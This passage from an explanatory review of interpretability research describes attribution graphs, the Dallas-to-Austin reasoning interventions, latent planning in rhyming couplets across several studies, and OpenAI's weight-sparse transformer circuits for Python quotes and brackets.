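A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of them doing nearly the same job. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only its first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. They want a supernode's members to promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

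Supernodes partly compensate for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had narrower features. A label such as "say Austin" therefore describes a group of features that a researcher assembled for one prompt, and another prompt may activate different features.

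Researchers use their judgement to group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their connections, depending on what they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher takes about two hours to read one graph.

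One method automatically groups features into supernodes by checking how each feature behaves on a few related prompts. A feature in the small open model Gemma-2 2B shows why this helps. On the Dallas prompt it was active on "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the other prompts it was most active on various small words just before "capital", such as "the" and "as", because it was actually a feature for saying "capital". For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes and reached a completeness of 0.83. A hand-labelled graph with 21 features in five supernodes reached 0.70.

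### The routes from Dallas to Austin

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand. Their simplified graph contains these connections:

- Dallas → Texas, with some help from features for the word "state"
- capital → say a capital
- Texas and say a capital → say Austin → the output "Austin"
- Texas and say a capital → the output "Austin" directly
- Dallas → say Austin

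The first three make up the two-step route. The model identifies the state and, in parallel, determines from the word "capital" that the output should be a capital. It needs both steps because "Texas" alone doesn't determine what to name in the state, and "say a capital" could lead to any capital.

The last connection is a shortcut that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both real two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning in this example. The shortcut might reflect a memorised association between the two cities, but the graph can't establish this. A direct edge means only that no other feature lies between the two nodes, and CLT features can skip many layers in which the original model may do further work.

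### Suppressing Dallas and swapping Texas

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. To suppress a group of features, they set each one to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Ameisen and colleagues found that merely setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when the features are off.

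A CLT feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, its contribution at layer 2 may help cause the contribution at layer 3, so adding both changes while the model runs could count the same effect twice. The researchers avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance and hold them fixed. The layers after the range then run normally.

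The results matched the graph:

| Suppressed group | Features that weakened | Features largely unaffected | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, say Austin | Say a capital | Capitals of other states |
| Capital | Say a capital, say Austin | Texas | – |
| Say a capital | – | – | Words other than capitals |

Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. With attention patterns frozen, a direct effect in the graph will almost certainly appear in the experiment, because both depend on the same fixed weights. The fall in Texas activation when Dallas is suppressed is therefore weak evidence for the graph. The fall in "say Austin" activation is stronger evidence where it depends on an intermediate step, because the graph could be wrong about indirect effects. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend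 on these details of the method.

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and got a similar graph, in which California features led to "say Sacramento". In the most convincing test, they then ran the Dallas prompt but suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping in another state gives stronger evidence than suppression alone. Damaging a model in the right place can easily stop it from giving the right answer, but random damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. So the model does use an internal representation of the state to choose the capital, at least when that representation is strong enough. The same kind of swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a larger boost, perhaps because they fit the circuit less well. These experiments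 don't explain how the model links California to its capital, Sacramento.

### Open tools

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that applies the method to open models. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library, and Decode Research connected it to the Neuronpedia website. Users there can group a graph's nodes and alter features to see how the output changes, without writing code. By the time of the five-organisation review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Neuronpedia also has a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 2B.

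The *circuit-tracer* library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Users can also ask why the model preferred one token to another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and reports that building one takes from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. A later version of the library, available on PyPI, also supports GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

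Training the transcoders takes the most time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. Transcoders that each cover a single layer are easier to train, and the library offers these for Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. The five-organisation review found that CLTs gave better graphs for the same number of parameters, but that single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

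Several groups have written their own software. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library for making graphs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide a library for training CLTs, which they used to train about a million features for Llama-3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The recorded activity of this small model would have filled about 20 terabytes, so they compressed it to around 4.

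### What other groups reproduced

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B and again found Texas features between the question and the answer. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and boosted the California features tenfold. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 0.441, to "Sacramento", with a probability of 0.303, and the probability of "Austin" fell to 0.087. The two-step route is therefore not unique to Claude, but such a large boost provides little evidence of how strongly Gemma relies on it in normal use.

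Using the same model, Birardi and Paulo made a graph for one city in each of the 50 states and tried all 2,450 swaps from one state to another, this time without freezing attention. In 72.8% of the swaps, the model's continuation contained at least the first token of the new state's capital. Swapping the same number of random features from the same layers worked in only 0.7% of cases. Features chosen purely for their high influence did little better, at 4.2%, so a feature's influence on the answer to one prompt doesn't make it useful for switching to another answer.

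The 72.8% is a generous count. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked if the standard one failed, and counted the best result. They gave the random features the same advantages, so the contrast is real. But some combinations boosted features for the new capital itself, which could produce its name without any intermediate state. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the supernode labels than for the two-step route. Success also varied by subject, from 77.8% of swaps for book authors to 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

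Other reproductions used different tasks. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude uses separate features for an idea and for the language it is expressed in. Hanna and colleagues found the same division in Gemma-2 2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The model normally continues with "baloncesto" ("basketball"), but when they suppressed the features for Spanish, it continued in English, still about basketball. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied CLTs to GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year, where earlier research had already established much of the mechanism. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a Gemma-3 model that takes images as well as text.

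The five-organisation review reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings and generally produced sensible graphs. But small models often behaved in less interesting ways than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in many cases error nodes accounted for so much of the graph that the researchers couldn't trace the circuit.

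## Planning the last word of a rhyming couplet

A language model writes one token at a time, but in a rhyming couplet the hardest constraint is on the last word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways a model could meet this constraint. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard for the rhyme and then choosing a last word that both rhymes and makes sense, though there might be no such word. Or it could plan, choosing a possible last word before starting the line and then writing the earlier words to lead up to it.

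To see which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does, researchers gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at every step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The attribution graph for "rabbit" contained an important group of features on the newline token, the line break after "grab it,", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject matter combining at the end of the second line to promote "rabbit".

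The main path through the graph runs as follows:

- Features on "it" activate features for rhyming with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
- The rhyme features activate features for candidate last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break.
- The candidate features promote features for saying "rabbit" on the last token before the rhyme, and these promote the word itself.

The full graph also contains features for earlier sounds in the last word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". The candidate features don't seem to be specialised for planning. For example, a "green" feature that the researchers found in another poem is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelt. The "rabbit" features look like a plan because they are active several words before "rabbit", in a text that has not mentioned a rabbit.

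A second graph, for the word "like", suggests that the candidate word also affects the words leading up to it. The same "rabbit" features promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Because the attention patterns are frozen, neither graph explains why attention heads carry information from the line break to the later words.

### Changing the planned word

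Interventions at the line break supported both graphs. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used its other candidate, "habit", and changed the words in between, producing lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". If the features had affected only the last word, one would expect the line to keep its comparison, as in "His hunger was like a starving habit". The researchers also suppressed rhyme features and injected other words and rhymes, sampling the whole line 500 times for each experiment, and found that the structure of the line changed along with its ending.

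Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted "green" at each token in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that this test used a single poem and that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered. However, Jacopin's own experiments make the result harder to dismiss as an artefact. In three smaller models, steering random features mostly had its strongest effect at the token just before the output, or no clear effect at any token, so steering does not by default produce an effect confined to a much earlier token.

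Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases the injected word overrode the rhyme with "light", but the model still built a grammatical line around it. Some results were more awkward, such as a robot "who tried to be helpful and green".

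The 70% describes what happens when a researcher puts a word at the line break, so it doesn't show how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan, and their results can't show which.

### How a text-only model represents sound

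The path to "rabbit" begins with rhyme features. The model has no direct access to how its tokens are pronounced, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for representations of sound in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model.

In the first experiment, a linear probe was trained on embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors, to predict which of 44 English phonemes (distinct speech sounds) a word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random vectors. So the embeddings already contain a good deal of information about pronunciation.

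The probe also provides a direction for each phoneme, which the researchers used to change how a word "sounds" to the model. They asked for words that rhyme with a given word and replaced its embedding E with

E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for a different vowel and c sets the strength of the change. With the word "leet", they replaced the "ee" sound with the vowel in "let". As they increased c, the model's suggestions tended to switch from words with the old vowel to words with the new one.

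To find the part of the model that uses this information, the researchers swapped activity between prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" and "track". One attention head in layer 12 had the largest effect, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the other answer. The next most important component scored 0.19. This "phoneme mover head" attends to the word that needs a rhyme and promotes tokens that sound like it, including tokens in other scripts, such as an Arabic letter pronounced "sh" for "plush". In 100 runs checked by hand, the model never found a correct rhyme when the head's output was phonetically incoherent. It also failed in 25 runs where the output was coherent, so coherent output from this head is not enough to produce a correct rhyme.

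Reduced to two dimensions, the vowel directions partly match the chart that phoneticians base on tongue position, with front vowels at one end and back vowels at the other. A few are out of place, including the vowel in "bit".

### Why a readable future word is not a plan

McLaughlin and colleagues showed that sound can be read from the embeddings, then that changing it changes the rhyme. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that claims about planning also need both kinds of evidence. They call planning latent when the model doesn't write out its plan, and they set two conditions for it. Suppose a model has read n tokens and will produce a word or concept t at position n + k, where k > 1.

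**Forward planning** requires an internal representation of t that causes the model to produce t at that later position.

**Backward planning** requires the same representation to cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for t.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already have an "Austin" representation active on "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. It would also be backward planning only if the representation helped cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

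A successful probe doesn't prove that a model is planning, though several earlier studies treated it as evidence of a plan. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information a probe can read. Their prompts give the first sentence of a children's story and ask for a second sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly all layers. They replaced all the activity on that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The sentences the models wrote also did little to prepare for a particular animal, since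 many animals could be "small" and "curious".

### Articles and couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen applied their two conditions to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was choosing between "a" and "an". The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models were sometimes right, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

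In the 14B model's graph for this prompt, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". Switching off such planned-word features made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong, while boosting random features did not help. The boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have much of the mechanism but to activate it unreliably. Far fewer planned-word features were active when these models wrongly wrote "a".

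When the researchers froze all the other features, the "accountant" feature had a much weaker effect on "an", which suggests that it acts largely through intermediate features rather than directly. The results were similar for "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. Treating the phrase as a single long word is a less plausible explanation there than it is for "an accountant". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb.

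The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. They examined circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began this line. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy over features for the sound of "-ayed", one for the vowel and another for the consonant. The rhyme features stayed active until the model wrote "laid". When the researchers boosted the features for an approaching line end too early, models larger than 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

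The choice of rhyme looks like improvisation that starts a few words before the end of the line. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their condition for forward planning. The words in between also changed, and in the larger models they changed more than random sampling would explain. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. With the steering still on, the model produced that rhyme about as often after its original words as after the new ones. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models do little backward planning in couplets.

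They found hints of planning over shorter distances. Some of the 14B model's graphs contained a feature for saying "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting that feature in the middle of a children's story could produce "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, at most 10% of outputs were coherent and contained the target word with a suitable lead-in.

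Hanna and Ameisen suggest that standard training puts little pressure on models to plan, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. A model that failed to predict "an" is still given "an" before it predicts "accountant". Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, might encourage more planning.

### Rhyme families in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method and reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and did without transcoders. Their unit was the rhyme family, a set of words that all rhyme with each other, such as "light" and "night". They chose ten families and used Claude to write 105 first lines for each, with 85 for building the steering vectors and 20 for testing them. To steer from one family to another,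 they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activity for the new family − average activity for the old family)

and added s to the residual stream at one layer and one token near the end of the first line. For each model and pair of families, they chose the layer and token that worked best.

After steering, most models rhymed with the new rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed too. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

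Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by removing the last word from second lines that a model had written, then having the model complete them again without the first line. The fragment "And stood for years, enduring every" doesn't indicate that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If the model still ends the line with "trick" or another word from the same rhyme family more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must make that rhyme more likely. This happened with all the models. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

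Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before giving its answer. Steering shifted the article in the right direction in all 23 models. They therefore describe implicit planning, which Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning, as a universal mechanism present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards.

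### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, 0.6B to 14B | 23, 1B to 32B |
| What they steered with | Transcoder features for rhyme sounds | Average difference between rhyme families |
| New rhyme under steering | About 40% at 14B, compared with 60% for normal rhyming | Close to the normal rate in most models |
| Test of whether the line leads to the rhyme | First line present and steering on | First line removed and steering off |
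| Result of that test | New words no better than the original ones | Above chance in every model |

The two studies define planning similarly, so their definitions explain little of the conflict. Both require a representation that affects the goal and intermediate words that make the goal more likely, and both accept a rhyme as a goal, not just one particular word. The studies differ more in how difficult their tests are. In the article tasks, Maar and colleagues tested whether steering shifted the balance between "a" and "an", while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose correctly. A model with 4 billion parameters can respond to steering and still usually get "an" wrong.

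For couplets, most of the conflict probably comes from differences between the two tests in the table. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can still see the first line, and the steering already pushes it towards the new rhyme. A modest contribution from the intermediate words could easily go unnoticed next to these strong influences. Maar and colleagues removed both, so even a slight tendency in the line towards its rhyme would show up. Both findings could therefore hold, with the intermediate words making the rhyme more likely but the models hardly relying on them to reach it.

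The test without the first line may also be too lenient, because it scores a stock phrase at the very end of a line as highly as a line that builds towards its rhyme from the start. Subject matter could also be a problem. First lines that end in "night" or "light" may tend to be about evenings, and a second line about an evening could lead to "night" without any planning. A steering vector averaged from such lines might encode their subject as well as their sound. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by rebuilding the training lines for some families so that no single word dominated.

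The difference in steering method probably explains why Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme more often than Hanna and Ameisen did. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so they may have changed only part of what the model uses. Maar and colleagues changed everything that differed on average between two rhyme families, at the most effective place. Jacopin objects that their vectors range in length from 4.0 in a small Llama model to 116.1 in a small Gemma model, so a multiplier of 1.5 means different things in different models. This is a fair reason not to rank the models, but it is less of a problem for the basic result, because a multiplier of 1 moves the average activity for one rhyme family to the average for the other, whatever scale the model uses.

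Both studies include Qwen-3, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement on its own. In both, planning is stronger in larger models.

### Whether the plan reaches the line break

Both studies' evidence for forward planning is hard to interpret because of where they steered. Hanna and Ameisen always steered at the end of the first line, and Maar and colleagues mostly steered on its last word, which determines the rhyme. Making the model represent "wing" as a word ending in "-ight" is much like editing the prompt. A model that didn't plan, and retrieved the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, would also follow the new rhyme. The line break is a better place to test because it contains no rhyme of its own. An effect there means that the model has carried the rhyme forward to the line break and later uses it from there. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at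 the line break in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break in 14 Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, probes at the line break did far better. These probes also clearly outperformed probes on the first word of the second line in every Gemma 3 model and in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

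To test whether the models use this information, they copied the activity at one token from a run on a line ending in "fear", for example, into a run on the same line ending in "fright". In one successful case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the results when they replaced the activity in all layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word (%) | New rhyme after replacing the line break (%) |
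|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and the largest Llama model, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect. These models seem to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they use it. Steering with average differences showed the same difference between the three families' largest models, so the finding doesn't depend on copying activity. But it rests on only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

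In Gemma-3-27B, the position that determines the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break partway through the model. Replacing the activations at the last word works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as replacing those at the line break begins to work. The most effective single-layer replacement produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced the shift to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Copying only what these heads transferred produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the strongest single-layer effect.

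Maar and colleagues traced the next step of the route in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. These heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they mainly affect the output at a few points, usually towards the end. In four couplets, copying the two heads' activity from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's next word.

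In small models, the line break seems to have no such role. Jacopin tried to repeat the token-by-token experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test on Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the natural rhyme and injecting "around" at the line break made the new line start with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but did not control the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which could miss a more abstract plan, so he also replaced all the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem whose previous line ended on a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

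Steering also gives less control over the particular word in the open models than it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models at the line break towards "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. On the prompt they report, this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model.

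## Closing quotes, matching brackets and tracking types in Python code

Python code often allows only one correct next token. For example, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used tasks like this to study circuits. They trained small models whose neurons have so few connections that a person can follow them, instead of training a transcoder to make an existing model readable.

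### Training a model with few connections

The models are close to GPT-2 in design. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. The training data was Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly all the weights are nonzero. After each training update, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share they kept, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

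A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few residual channels. Spreading a concept over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis describes, would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere. Training therefore favours giving a concept its own neuron or channel.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge between nodes is one nonzero weight. These nodes are much smaller than the ones in GPT-2's name circuit, which are whole attention heads.

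A node that is switched off keeps its average value over ordinary training text. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues then took the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Swapping in activity from a paired prompt made good scores much easier to get, but it would have missed the parts that handle what both prompts share, such as a variable's name. In the reverse test, the researchers removed only the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed.

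### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The string begins with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to finish it with the matching quote:

- At the opening token, the first MLP layer activates two neurons. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of quote. The "quote type" neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key, the signal that queries are matched against, and the quote type as its value, the information that it copies.
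- At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the position with the largest key, which is the opening quote, and copies the quote type from there. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model writes.

Because the head uses one channel for each job, its calculation is short. Leaving out constant scale factors, it is

output = Σⱼ aⱼtⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·dⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·dᵢ)

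where dⱼ and tⱼ are the detector and the quote type at position j, and q is the query. The circuit thus explains why the head attends to the opening quote as well as what it copies from there. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns leave out the first of these.

Gao and colleagues tested the simplification of a constant query on ordinary code. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few edges, the researchers are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without choosing a task first. However, some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

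### Counting brackets with an average

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is nested inside another list, with `]]`. The starting vector for `[` writes to three residual channels, which a head in layer 2 combines into an "open bracket" signal. This head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to every token and computes an average:

depth signal ≈ (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens so far)

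A head in layer 4 uses the depth signal as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no output. The head has an attention sink, a learned term that absorbs attention when no token matches the query strongly. When the depth signal is weak, the sink absorbs nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. A strong signal overcomes the sink, and the head promotes `]]`.

Gao and colleagues had to simplify the circuit by hand to produce the final diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled two values to make up for parts they considered redundant. They say they are "reasonably confident" in this explanation and "confident" in the one for quotes.

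Because the model averages over tokens, its depth signal depends on the length of the list as well as the number of open brackets. Suppose a nested list has two open brackets in 10 tokens, giving a signal of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length gives 0.1. A nested list of 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one when a comment before the list contains unmatched open brackets. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes. They confirmed the error on long nested lists in the complete model, where the errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal.

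This is stronger support than the misleading prompts gave for GPT-2's name circuit, because few people would guess that lengthening a nested list makes a model treat it as unnested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may compute an average too, but the same error could have another cause.

Other dense models certainly have trouble with depth. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested several on closing nested parentheses, where the correct token contains between one and four of them:

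| Model | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |

In these models, a few components reliably promoted the correct token when it was needed, but they all promoted it at other times too. The answer seems to come from many of these unselective contributions combined, a more complicated mechanism than the sparse model's single depth channel.

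### Remembering the type of a variable

In the third task, a program contains either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When `current` appears again, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`. A head in layer 6 then attends from the later `current` to that token, which carries the same name, and copies the type from it. GPT-2's previous token heads and induction heads work together in much the same way.

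The circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues outline it only roughly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the explanations of such harder tasks as partial but good enough to predict the model's behaviour.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits further but made it worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank its circuits and improved its predictions.

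A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of equal ability, for both training and use. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the chip units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still reports this limit.

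To learn about dense models anyway, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between the two. Before every attention and MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

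Gao and colleagues then gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They identified a channel for quote type in the sparse model, calculated the change that would make it represent a single quote, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment with a channel for lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. They show that the two models' representations correspond at one point, but they don't establish that the dense model performs the same steps as the sparse one.

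### Circuits that the search constructs

The search for a circuit can mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method with small models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, with a weaker result on a third. Drori then invented a nonsensical task in which the correct next word is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The models had no reason to learn this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

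The search has so many possible removals to choose from that it can find combinations that produce almost any answer. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name, but in one of Drori's circuits it spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In other circuits, a node responded to something different once the rest of the model was removed.

Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the search prompts, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly use the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches produced a circuit that relied on the second name and was almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

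Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, but acknowledges that using averages might have been more faithful. The results are therefore a serious problem for using circuit size as a measure of understanding. They are less of a problem for the quote and bracket circuits, because Gao and colleagues checked those by hand and the errors on long lists occurred in a model with nothing removed.

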